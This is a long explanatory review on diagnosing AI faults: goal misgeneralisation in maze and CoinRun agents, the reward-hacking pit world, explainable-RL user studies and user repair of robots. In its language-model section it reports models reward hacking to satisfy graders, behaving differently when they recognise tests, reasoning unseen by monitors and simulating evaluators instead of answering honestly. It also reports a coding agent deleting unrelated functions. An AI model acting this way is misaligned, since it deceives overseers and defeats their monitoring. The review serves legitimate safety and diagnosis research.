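Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training, the agent still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large. In another maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and chests outnumbered keys two to one during training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half the keys.

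Looking inside the CoinRun agent did not reveal a single wrong goal either. The training method linked an *actor*, which chooses actions, to a *critic*, which estimates future return. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the end wall, with or without a coin there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimates therefore suggested the goal "reach the wall", while the agent's behaviour fitted "keep going right".

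### How this differs from a loss of competence

An agent meets Shah and colleagues' definition if, in the new situation, it has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour does not fit that goal and does fit some other goal. They count an agent as capable of a task if a little further training or prompting would make it do the task well. The definition does not require the agent to have desires or an internal representation of a goal.

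Their sphere-visiting agent shows why the distinction matters. In training, it had to visit the spheres in a certain order, and a partner often showed the way. When the researchers gave it a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed this partner around the obstacles and collected penalty after penalty, even though its observations included its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent with the flipped view lost little reward because it got stuck, and an agent must be able to navigate to collect so many penalties.

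Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal test of whether pursuit of some goal explains a trajectory better than a fixed rule linking observations to actions. In a small gridworld, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralising policy was pursuing a goal, against 0.07 for one that had lost its competence. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments. Their definition also requires the reward to be low, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally specify how low.

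Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking in that the failing agent earns low reward. The circling boat scored highly by its training reward, but the CoinRun agent scores badly by its training reward when the coin is moved.

This failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$ by asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When prompted to evaluate $6 + 2$, Gopher output "What's 6?" before giving an answer. They designed many of the cases in their paper to produce the failure, and acknowledge that these reveal little about how often it happens in practice.

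### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this more systematically. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them again with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

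Nothing in training determined these choices, yet they were fairly consistent. Scores fitted for each agent, one per object, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.73 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

Brown and Young then predicted the preferences from the training history alone. In their model, training on one object also raises the value of others that resemble it. If all values start at zero and training continues until it settles, the value of a new object $\phi'$ after training on an object $\phi$ is

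$$v(\phi') = v(\phi)\,\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^{2}}$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ list the objects' features and the matrix $S$ describes how strongly each feature affects learning. If every feature counted equally and separately, an agent trained on a red cross would give a red ring half the value of the cross, because the ring shares one feature of two. If shape counted for more, a blue cross would get more than half and a red ring less. A version of the model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

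Shape counted for more than colour in these agents, but Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, and when they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The results differed even though both teams used image-processing networks and the same learning algorithm, so a bias measured in one set-up may not hold in another. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history and tested only in mazes.

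### Training on situations that separate the goals

Since variety in training helps, designers could look for the levels where two candidate goals come apart and train on those more often. The difficulty is that they may not know what the wrong goal is. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, select levels by *regret*, the shortfall between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets:

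$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected return. If an agent has learned to go to the corner of a maze, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is somewhere else. A program that picks levels with high regret will therefore pick these, even if nobody foresaw that the agent might learn to seek the corner instead of the cheese.

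Ordinary training can fail to correct an agent that pursues the wrong goal when levels where the two goals require different behaviour are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and such levels make up 1 per cent of the total. An agent that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible return, it may well produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret cannot fail this way, because its return is near the best possible for any mix of levels.

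In their experiments, ordinary training on randomly sampled levels led to goal misgeneralisation in two of three maze tasks unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels separated the goals. In the third task, 1 per cent was enough. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded with less. The strongest method worked in all three tasks at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000.

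That method used a separate program to calculate the best possible return on each level, which designers of realistic tasks will seldom have. When the researchers estimated the best return from the agent's own past attempts instead, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests. The approach also needs a way to generate separating levels and a reward that is reliable in them. Such a reward is hard to write, because a designer who never imagined a situation may have written a bad reward for it.

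Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person which goal was correct. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun test levels without reward, and their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The person saw a typical image for each and picked the correct function. After further training on it, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 65.42 per cent for an agent that pursued both candidates without asking. The algorithm is proprietary and its developers ran the test, but the result suggests that a single answer can help a lot if the question distinguishes between the right goals.

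### Was the reward really right?

Some researchers would say that CoinRun's reward was incomplete. *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that if training successfully optimises its objective, any failure to carry over to deployment is an *outer alignment* failure, meaning a fault in the objective. (*Inner alignment* concerns whether the agent pursues the objective it was trained on.) On this view, the agent learned what training rewarded, which was reaching the end of the level just as much as reaching the coin.

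In CoinRun, the reward function does distinguish the two goals, because it rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it lies. Only the choice of training levels hid the difference. Shah and colleagues therefore describe the feedback in such cases as "underspecified" rather than incorrect.

The reply is weaker when the reward comes from people's judgements, because no code determines what the reward would have been in situations nobody judged. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that earns a reward whenever programmers merge its changes. If the programmers merge only useful changes during training, their decisions are consistent with both "write useful code" and "get people to click the merge button". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained to answer questions may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of being honest, even if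 every evaluation in training was correct.

The choice of description matters mainly because different descriptions point to different repairs. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests asking whether the misbehaviour came mainly from incorrect training rewards or from the agent's inductive biases. If the rewards were incorrect, someone has to change them. If they were correct but uninformative, the agent needs new situations or different biases, because changing the reward for situations it never meets in training has no effect.

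It can be hard to tell whether an agent failed because its feedback was wrong or because it learned the wrong lesson from correct feedback. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful requests, so "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all the feedback. But OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred harmful answers. More examples of harmful requests would help if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, they would reinforce the fault unless the instructions changed.

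*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can also occur together. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* proposes that designers decide which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. That seems sensible, since the most practical repair need not be where the fault lies. Leike and colleagues note that a reward model may need to compensate for an agent's weaknesses as well as capture what the user wants. If a robot's arm tends to overshoot by ten centimetres and a parent wants it to stay twenty centimetres from a child, the designer could penalise it for coming within thirty.

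## Why is it hard to tell what went wrong?

Different faults can produce the same behaviour. *Diagnosis* means finding which part of the training set-up or the agent caused the behaviour. In a small enough world, a designer can do this by calculation. In larger ones, people have to rely on explanations and tests. For language models, they also rely on what the model writes and what happens inside it.

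### One pit, two causes

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a teaching tool in which an agent should walk from one corner of a five-by-five grid to the opposite corner, which takes at least eight steps. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching that corner and loses 0.1 for each step on the way. Two cells are pits, and entering one ends the attempt with a reward of −10. Students can edit these numbers, and if they change the pit's reward to either +5 or +20, the agent learns to walk into a pit. Jueng ran both versions ten times with different random seeds, and the trained agent walked into a pit every time.

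The two causes are opposites. Both pits are four steps from the start, and for the first three of those steps the agent is still on a shortest route to the goal. The choice that matters comes beside the pit, where the goal is five steps away. With a discount factor of 0.95, walking on to the goal is then worth

$$0.95^4 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3) \approx 7.77$$

The pit is the better choice only if its reward is higher than this value. A reward of +20 is high enough, so the agent that goes to the pit has found the best policy for its reward, and the problem is the reward. At +5, the best policy is still to go to the goal, which gives a return of 6.38 from the start, compared with 4.00 for the pit. An agent that goes to the pit in this case has failed to learn the best policy for its reward.

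The learning algorithm, Q-learning, explains how this happens. It keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in cell $s$, and corrects one entry after every step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right)$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and a value from the latest step, which is the reward $r$ plus the highest discounted estimate for any action $b$ in the next cell, $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$, which the tool sets to 0.3 by default, is the weight on the latest step. If the estimates start at zero, the first fall into a +5 pit raises the estimate for that move to 1.5, and the second raises it to 2.55. The agent acts at random in 30 per cent of steps and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate, which beside the pit is now the move into it. Because falling in ends the attempt,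 the agent has little chance to find a better move. In Jueng's +5 runs, every training episode ended in a pit.

To tell the causes apart, Jueng calculated the best policy with *value iteration*, which finds the highest achievable return from every cell, and compared it with the policy the agent had learned. If the two agree and the behaviour is still unwanted, the reward is wrong. If they differ, the agent has not learned the best policy for its reward, though the reward may also be wrong.

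Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking. A designer who did the same might raise the reward at the goal, which would have no effect on an agent that never gets there. In the +20 case, encouraging more exploration would not help either.

The comparison also has to cover the situations where the agent fails. On its training levels, the CoinRun agent behaved as a good policy for its reward would. The difference appeared only when the researchers moved the coin.

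### Why this check is rarely available

Value iteration requires the result of every action in every state. Jueng's grid has 25 cells and four actions. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses MicroRTS in its experiments, a deliberately simple strategy game whose map can be 16 by 16 cells. Even if each cell could only be empty or occupied, there would be $2^{256}$ layouts, or about $10^{77}$, and the game records 27 features for every cell. Nobody could even list the states of a household or the internet.

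A weaker test is to look for any policy that earns more than the agent under the same reward. If one exists, the agent has not learned all it could. A student can show this in the +5 world by steering to the goal by hand, without calculating anything. But failing to find a better policy doesn't prove that the agent's is the best. Human players of CoastRunners scored lower than the circling boat, which is consistent with a faulty reward, but some untried way of playing might score higher than both.

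### Damage that appears late

In the pit world, the agent makes its mistake and suffers the result on the same step. In most tasks, the result can come many steps later. Suppose a household robot passes its charging dock at step 40 with little battery left. At step 300 it stops in a dark hallway, where someone trips over it. Anyone who examines step 300 will find no bad decision, because by then the robot had no power to do anything else.

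If $V^*(s)$ is the best return achievable from state $s$, the loss at step $t$ is

$$\ell_t = V^*(s_t) - \left[r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})\right]$$

When chance plays no part, this loss is zero if the agent picks a best action, and the discounted losses add up to the total shortfall in return. For the +5 agent, the first three losses are zero and the fourth is 2.77. For the robot, the large loss comes at step 40. Unfortunately, designers of large environments don't know $V^*$.

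In a simulator, researchers can test what caused an accident by rewinding to an earlier step, making the agent do something else and seeing whether the accident still happens. They can't do this after an accident in a family's home, because the events can't be replayed.

The cause may also be missing from the trajectory, even when the trajectory is a complete record of what the agent saw and did. For example, ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins because of a reward used during training, so reading those conversations would not have revealed the cause.

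### What an explanation can describe

*Explainable reinforcement learning* tries to make agents' behaviour understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events or a single action. Researchers have not agreed on a standard classification, but for diagnosis it helps to ask what information each kind of explanation gives the user. The table applies five kinds to the agent standing beside the pit.

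| What the explanation describes | What the user gets | What it would show beside the pit |
|---|---|---|
| Influential inputs | A picture highlighting what most affects the choice | Probably the pit, at both +5 and +20 |
| The next action | A sentence naming the move | The move into the pit, in both cases |
| Expected future reward | A forecast of how much reward will come, and when | A reward of 5 or 20 on the next step |
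| Similar past episodes | A clip from training | The agent falling into the pit |
| A contrast with another action | A reason for not doing something else | A lower estimate for walking on |

None of these separates the two causes by itself. The contrast comes closest, because the +5 agent's estimate for walking on is far below the true value of 7.77, but the user has to know the true value to notice. A large set of past episodes would also help by showing that the agent had never reached the goal. Contrasts are relatively scarce, and Saulières notes that the field has few *counterfactual explanations*, which identify what would have to be different for the agent to act differently.

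Even someone who knows the whole policy has to compare it with the reward and with what the agent experienced in training to find the cause. Some researchers build policies that people can read, such as decision trees or lists of rules, and others train a readable copy of an opaque policy. But a rule such as "go right three times, then down" would be the same whether the reward was +5 or +20.

### Identifying an agent's goal

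Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people work out what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Each agent had a different reward:

- 1 for every dot eaten;
- 1 for every energy pill, and for every ghost eaten while a pill made the ghosts edible;
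- 0.5 for every time step survived;
- −0.5 for every time step alive, which encourages the agent to lose a life as quickly as possible.

The researchers recruited 100 participants online in North America and the UK. Each participant saw moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. There were four questions for each of four explanation methods, and guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. In the table, an answer counts as confident if the participant chose "confident" or "very confident".

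| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct among confident answers | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 56.8% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 36.7% | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 27.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 23.9% | 3.23 |

Only the videos beat guessing for all four goals. The forecasts of reward reached 50.5 per cent accuracy for the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative forecasts, but they were little better than guessing for the other three goals. The maps of influential inputs misled people, and the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues explain that such maps work only if the parts of the screen that influence the network are the ones people think matter for a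 given goal.

The best explanation was just footage of the agent playing. Even so, participants who saw the dot-eating agent thought it was after pills and ghosts at least as often as they recognised its real goal.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were confident in 55 per cent of their answers about the next-action explanations, but only 28 per cent of those answers were right. They also rated these explanations almost as highly as the videos for understanding. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies with different tasks, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, also found high confidence and poor performance. A developer who picks a debugging tool because its explanations feel clear could easily pick one that doesn't help.

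Towers and colleagues acknowledge that the task or the explanations confused some participants, and that four questions per method is few. They also saw agents make moves that did not suit the agents' goals, which may have made those goals harder to recognise. As with the pit, an agent that has learned its goal badly can look like one with a different goal. But the test was easier than real diagnosis in one respect, because a developer does not start with a list of four goals that is sure to include the right one.

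### When explanations do help

Other recent studies have had better results. Zhang and colleagues gave eight experienced strategy-game players diagrams of how the numbers of different units in MicroRTS affect one another. One diagram showed that more barracks lead to more long-range units, which reduce the enemy's heavy units. The players then predicted what would happen a few steps later. They got all eight questions right with the diagrams and four without, although when they had no diagrams they could look back at earlier states and see scores for how much each input mattered.

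With so few answers, chance could easily have contributed to the gap. If the diagrams made no difference and the answers were independent, about one study in 13 would still show a gap at least this large in either direction. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and caution that the diagrams model the agent's behaviour, not its internal computations. In a smaller version of MicroRTS, their method predicted the agent's actions correctly 86 per cent of the time, so errors in the explanation could also mislead a user.

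Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams of simulated robots that could each see only their immediate surroundings. The paper's summaries listed which robots did which tasks and in what order. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these summaries and 3.1 with a separate chart for each robot. In a second study, 21 participants saw answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. These answers could express uncertainty, for instance by stating that one task may have to come before another. Participants made significantly better predictions with them than with an older method that left out the uncertainty.

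Again, people's impressions did not always match their performance. Participants did clearly better with the new summaries but rated them significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. Boggess and colleagues compared their methods with other explanations, so the results do not show how well people would have done with no explanation.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the difference from Towers and colleagues' results. Their participants had to infer a long-term goal from a single moment of play. Boggess and colleagues asked about the order of tasks, which their summaries described directly, and Zhang and colleagues asked about the next few steps, using features experts had chosen for this game. Explanations seem to help most when they contain the information needed to answer the question.

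Predicting behaviour is also easier than diagnosing it. Someone can correctly predict that Jueng's agent will walk into the pit at both +5 and +20 without knowing which repair to make. None of the three studies asked people to distinguish a bad reward from a failure to learn.

### What tests can show about a language model

Developers usually start by testing a language-model agent's behaviour, but a clean result can be misleading. The model that Anthropic trained in hackable environments looked aligned in tests without a clear grader, and ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of the problem.

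If a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of situations, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. If 1,000 tests find no misbehaviour, we can be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for situations like the ones tested. If the model misbehaves only when there is a grader to satisfy, tests without a grader will not reveal this, however many are run.

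In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour separately from misalignment that depends on context. It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely in the models the report covers, partly because of alignment tests and experience with earlier models. But it acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than expected.

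*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it checked the company's reasoning but did not retest the models.

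### Written reasoning as evidence

Unlike robots and Atari agents, many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can point directly to a cause. For example, when Anthropic's reward-hacking model misbehaved, its reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader. A transcript like that is a reason to check the training rewards first.

However, a model's written reasoning may be becoming weaker evidence of what went wrong. If a model reaches a decision without writing down the reason, even an accurate transcript may omit the cause. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Technical primer* (2026),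 from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many techniques are still poorly understood.

Even informative reasoning can suggest a cause more easily than it can confirm one. To confirm a cause, investigators would run the model again with one circumstance changed, such as the presence of a grader, and see whether its behaviour changes. This is the language-model version of rewinding a simulator, and it requires access to the model. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lacked that access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them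 that its own researchers could not either.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research studies a model's internal activity, so it does not depend on what the model writes. Lindsey explains that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation drove its decision. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. It now prioritises research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

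One promising method translates a model's internal activity into text. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes how one model writes a description of the activity and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped trace the model's spontaneous answers in Russian to malformed training data. In a separate test, AI agents using the method found why a deliberately flawed model misbehaved, without seeing its training data. Unlike the explanations in the Ms. Pacman study, the method here led from behaviour back to a cause in training.

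The same method can help developers judge how far to trust their tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, it found that more than 5 per cent of cases showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this in writing. The method also found such signs in about 4 per cent of ordinary conversations, so a rate just above 5 per cent is weak evidence. Even a model that recognises a test may behave the same outside one. To find out, researchers would have to change how realistic the test seems and compare the results.

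Other tools detect a particular kind of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and can be detected with *probes*. These are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes can run while an agent works, and could direct investigators to the relevant part of a long transcript. But even a correct flag does not show which training environment the model learned the habit in, or whether it would do the same elsewhere.

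Interpretability techniques are also least mature for the systems whose failures are hardest to diagnose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting as agents in complex environments over long chains of thought. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

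## Can a user without expertise find and repair a fault?

Interpretability tools and controlled reruns require access to a model and the training to use it. A robot's owner usually has neither, but can see when the robot does something wrong. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi used their two-way explanations for a *Super Mario Bros.* bot to test whether seeing the mistake is enough for a user to find and repair the fault.

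### A bot that runs into enemies

Instead of the screen image, the bot's state is a short list of facts: the terrain in a three-by-three grid, the distance to the nearest enemy, whether Mario can jump, whether he is near a cliff, and a few similar items. The bot learned on the game's original first level. The researchers then built a level with unfamiliar situations, and the bot failed at three points. At one, Mario ran straight into an enemy because there were coins above him.

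A user who sees this pauses the game, goes back to the moment when Mario should have jumped, and selects "why didn't" and "jump right" from a panel. About five seconds later an explanation appears, with four parts:

| Part | How the system produces it | What it gave for this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | Finds the two features most common in states of similar value where the bot picks the same action | The square to the right is empty, and the enemy is far ahead |
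| Danger | Puts the learned chance of reaching a state with negative reward into words | Running right is certain to be safe |
| Short-term goal | Simulates two seconds and finds which part of the reward grows most | Make progress to the right |
| Contrast | Compares the user's action with the bot's, and looks for a feature value that would change the choice | Jumping makes no progress and is worse in the long run, but the bot would jump if the square held a pipe |

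The part about danger reveals the fault. The bot's model of the game rates running as certainly safe when Mario is about to die. The contrast suggests that the bot has learned to jump over pipes but not over this enemy. The wording can also hide a danger, because the system describes any probability up to 10 per cent as "impossible". A bot that took ten risks of 10 per cent each could have a 65 per cent chance of dying.

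The user repairs the fault by editing the same explanation through dropdown menus. In the paper's example, the corrected explanation lists the enemy's horizontal and vertical distance as the relevant features, "jump right" as the action and "kill an enemy" as the goal.

### From an edited explanation to a patch

The system turns the edited explanation into a *patch*, a small policy that replaces the old one in certain states. It builds a restricted training environment that matches the situation and the features the user named. The bot practises there with the user's goal as its only reward, choosing its actions by this rule:

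$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{fix}} & \text{during the opening steps} \\ \text{a random action} & \text{afterwards, with probability } \psi \\ \pi(s) & \text{afterwards, with probability } 1-\psi \end{cases}$$

Here $a_{\text{fix}}$ is the user's suggested action and $\pi$ is the bot's policy. The probability $\psi$ starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 with every failure, so after 16 failures the bot would choose every action beyond the opening steps at random. Practice ends after three successes or a set number of failures. The system then computes a new policy from this experience and copies it to every state with the features the user named. All this takes about 5 to 30 seconds on a laptop.

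Copying saves the user from correcting the same mistake at every enemy, but it can change the bot's behaviour in a very large number of situations. The bot's variables allow about 62 million combinations of values, though many of them can't occur in the game. The enemy's horizontal and vertical distances have seven possible values each, so about 1.3 million combinations share any given pair of distances. In all of these, the bot now follows a policy trained only to kill an enemy, with no reward for getting through the level.

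A patch can work even if nobody knows what caused the fault. In Jueng's pit world, a user could suggest the step past the pit as the action and the far corner as the goal. That would give the +5 agent the experience it lacked and remove the reward that drew the +20 agent into the pit.

### What 13 users managed

Eight of the 13 participants had a background in computer science, and all 13 had played the game. Twelve got the bot to finish the level. Fixing the three faults took 24.67 minutes on average. Eight of the 13 made every change they wanted, including any to the bot's style of play, such as making it attack enemies behind it. Others were limited by the state description and the system's short time scale.

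Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried the traditional fix, changing the reward and retraining. They made eight new bots, each taking 3 to 7 hours. Two still had all three faults, and the other six had only one left, running into enemies. Patching is much faster, at 5 to 30 seconds, but that figure excludes the time the user spends finding the right frame and filling in the menus, and a patch only adjusts a finished policy.

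From these results, the researchers tentatively attribute the collisions to an inaccurate model of the game and the other two faults to a badly specified reward. The false safety rating supports the first explanation. The second is less certain, because retraining gave the bots new experience as well as a new reward, and either could have removed the faults. The researchers acknowledge that they need a better way to understand the causes.

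The study shows that people without expertise can repair this bot, but it does not show that the explanations helped, because no control group used the same menus without them. Anyone who has played *Super Mario Bros.* knows that Mario should jump when an enemy approaches, and could have filled in the menus without reading the explanation. With only 13 participants, the success rate among similar users could also be anywhere from about 64 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Success meant finishing the level that contained the faults, so it is not known whether the patches made the bot worse on other levels.

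The method also depends on a state description that experts built by hand. Users can tell the bot about enemies and jumps because the designers had already defined both. A robot that works directly from camera images has no such description for its owner to edit.

### Showing a scene in which the robot would have succeeded

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) studies policies that do take images as input. In its example, a factory-trained robot crashes when its owner asks for a mug, because the mug is glass and the robot has seen only ceramic and metal ones. The owner sees the crash but could easily blame the coffee table instead of the mug's material.

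The system asks the owner to demonstrate the task once. It then edits the image of the scene, looking for the smallest change that would make the existing policy act as the owner did:

$$\min_{\text{edits}}\ (\text{number of features changed}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t^{\text{edited}} - a_t^{\text{owner}}| < \epsilon \ \text{ at every step } t$$

If putting a ceramic mug in the same place is enough for the policy to succeed, the system shows the owner that run and prompts them to say whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the system makes a copy of the demonstration for every other available material, keeps the owner's actions unchanged, and trains the policy on all the copies. If the owner says yes, perhaps because they consider a glass object a cup and not a mug, the system trains the policy on the original demonstration alone. The cycle repeats until the owner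 reports no failure.

In a simulated robot-arm task where objects came in 81 colours, an owner could turn one demonstration into about 81 by saying that colour was irrelevant. The edited scene is also better evidence of what caused a failure than the Mario bot's list of common features, because the system has changed one thing and checked that the policy then succeeds.

In a pilot without edited scenes, none of the five users did better than chance at choosing the features that mattered. Two included too many because they weren't sure what would affect the robot, and three left some out because they didn't imagine how else the scene could look. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses across 12 tasks in three simulated environments. They identified the cause of failure significantly more often with the edited scenes than without them, and the gain was largest in the robot-arm environment,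 which had the most features to choose from. Policies trained on the better answers also performed better.

The job was easier in the study than it would be at home. Participants judged each failure first without the edited scene and then with it, so they had a second look. The demonstrations came from a program that performed the task perfectly. The researchers also supplied the list of possible features and the image editor, and tried every edit.

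When a feature mattered for their assigned task, participants recognised this 79 per cent of the time. The other 21 per cent is a concern because the system multiplies wrong answers as efficiently as right ones. It also treats a feature as wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant, so an owner cannot accept blue and green mugs but reject red ones.

### Correcting robots in plain language

Newer systems let users say what is wrong instead of choosing from a list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the features that a robot's reward depends on. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen it to cover all electronic devices, and drop an irrelevant feature about a bowl. Demonstrations then determine how much each feature counts. In seven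 simulated navigation scenarios, the learned rewards produced between 91 and 100 per cent of the best possible score. A method that could only add features scored as low as 59 per cent.

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, typed corrections for a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the other two methods for understanding what they meant. Using their corrections, along with demonstrations from experts, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of a five-stage sequence, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. But participants saw the ideal movement beside the robot's own, so they never had to work out what they wanted. FLEX also relies on common sense about what people prefer, which fails for unusual preferences. It ignores the "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop".

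A sentence can repair only some kinds of fault. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) classified the failures of two robot policies on 90 simulated tasks. The policy misread a phrase such as "the middle bowl" in about half of the instructions that led to failures, and picked the wrong object in roughly a quarter. In another 5 to 7 per cent, it stopped partway through a task with several steps. It had the right target and plan in only the remaining 22 or 23 per cent, where it moved too far, too little or with the wrong force.

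Kwon and colleagues' method addresses that last kind. Given the correction "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", it pushes the arm downwards during that second and otherwise leaves the policy alone. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, the method raised its success at picking up and placing objects from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With an unfamiliar object, success rose from 2 to 24. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero, as the researchers had expected, because the arm could not get through the steps. They wrote the corrections themselves, so the results do not show that an ordinary owner would judge the size and timing equally well.

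*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that stores users' corrections for later use. A language model writes the robot's control program, revises it after comments such as "grasp the cup from the top", and saves the lesson in a library. Six participants first taught a robot to stand a cup on a table. On a second task, standing a box on a shelf, they needed an average of 0.83 corrections per trial with their own library and 4.67 without one. When they could give no corrections, the robot succeeded for four of the six with the library and for none without it.

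Two of the six participants had robots that failed on the second task, and both were among the three who had given only one correction on the first. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but Chen and colleagues describe a plausible reason. If a grasp happens to succeed, nobody corrects it, so the library contains nothing to help when the same grasp fails later.

### Correcting software agents

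Faults in an agent's software work are easier for a user to overlook than a robot missing a cup. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coding agent that fixes a bug but also removes unrelated functions, or writes a fix so convoluted that it takes a long time to review.

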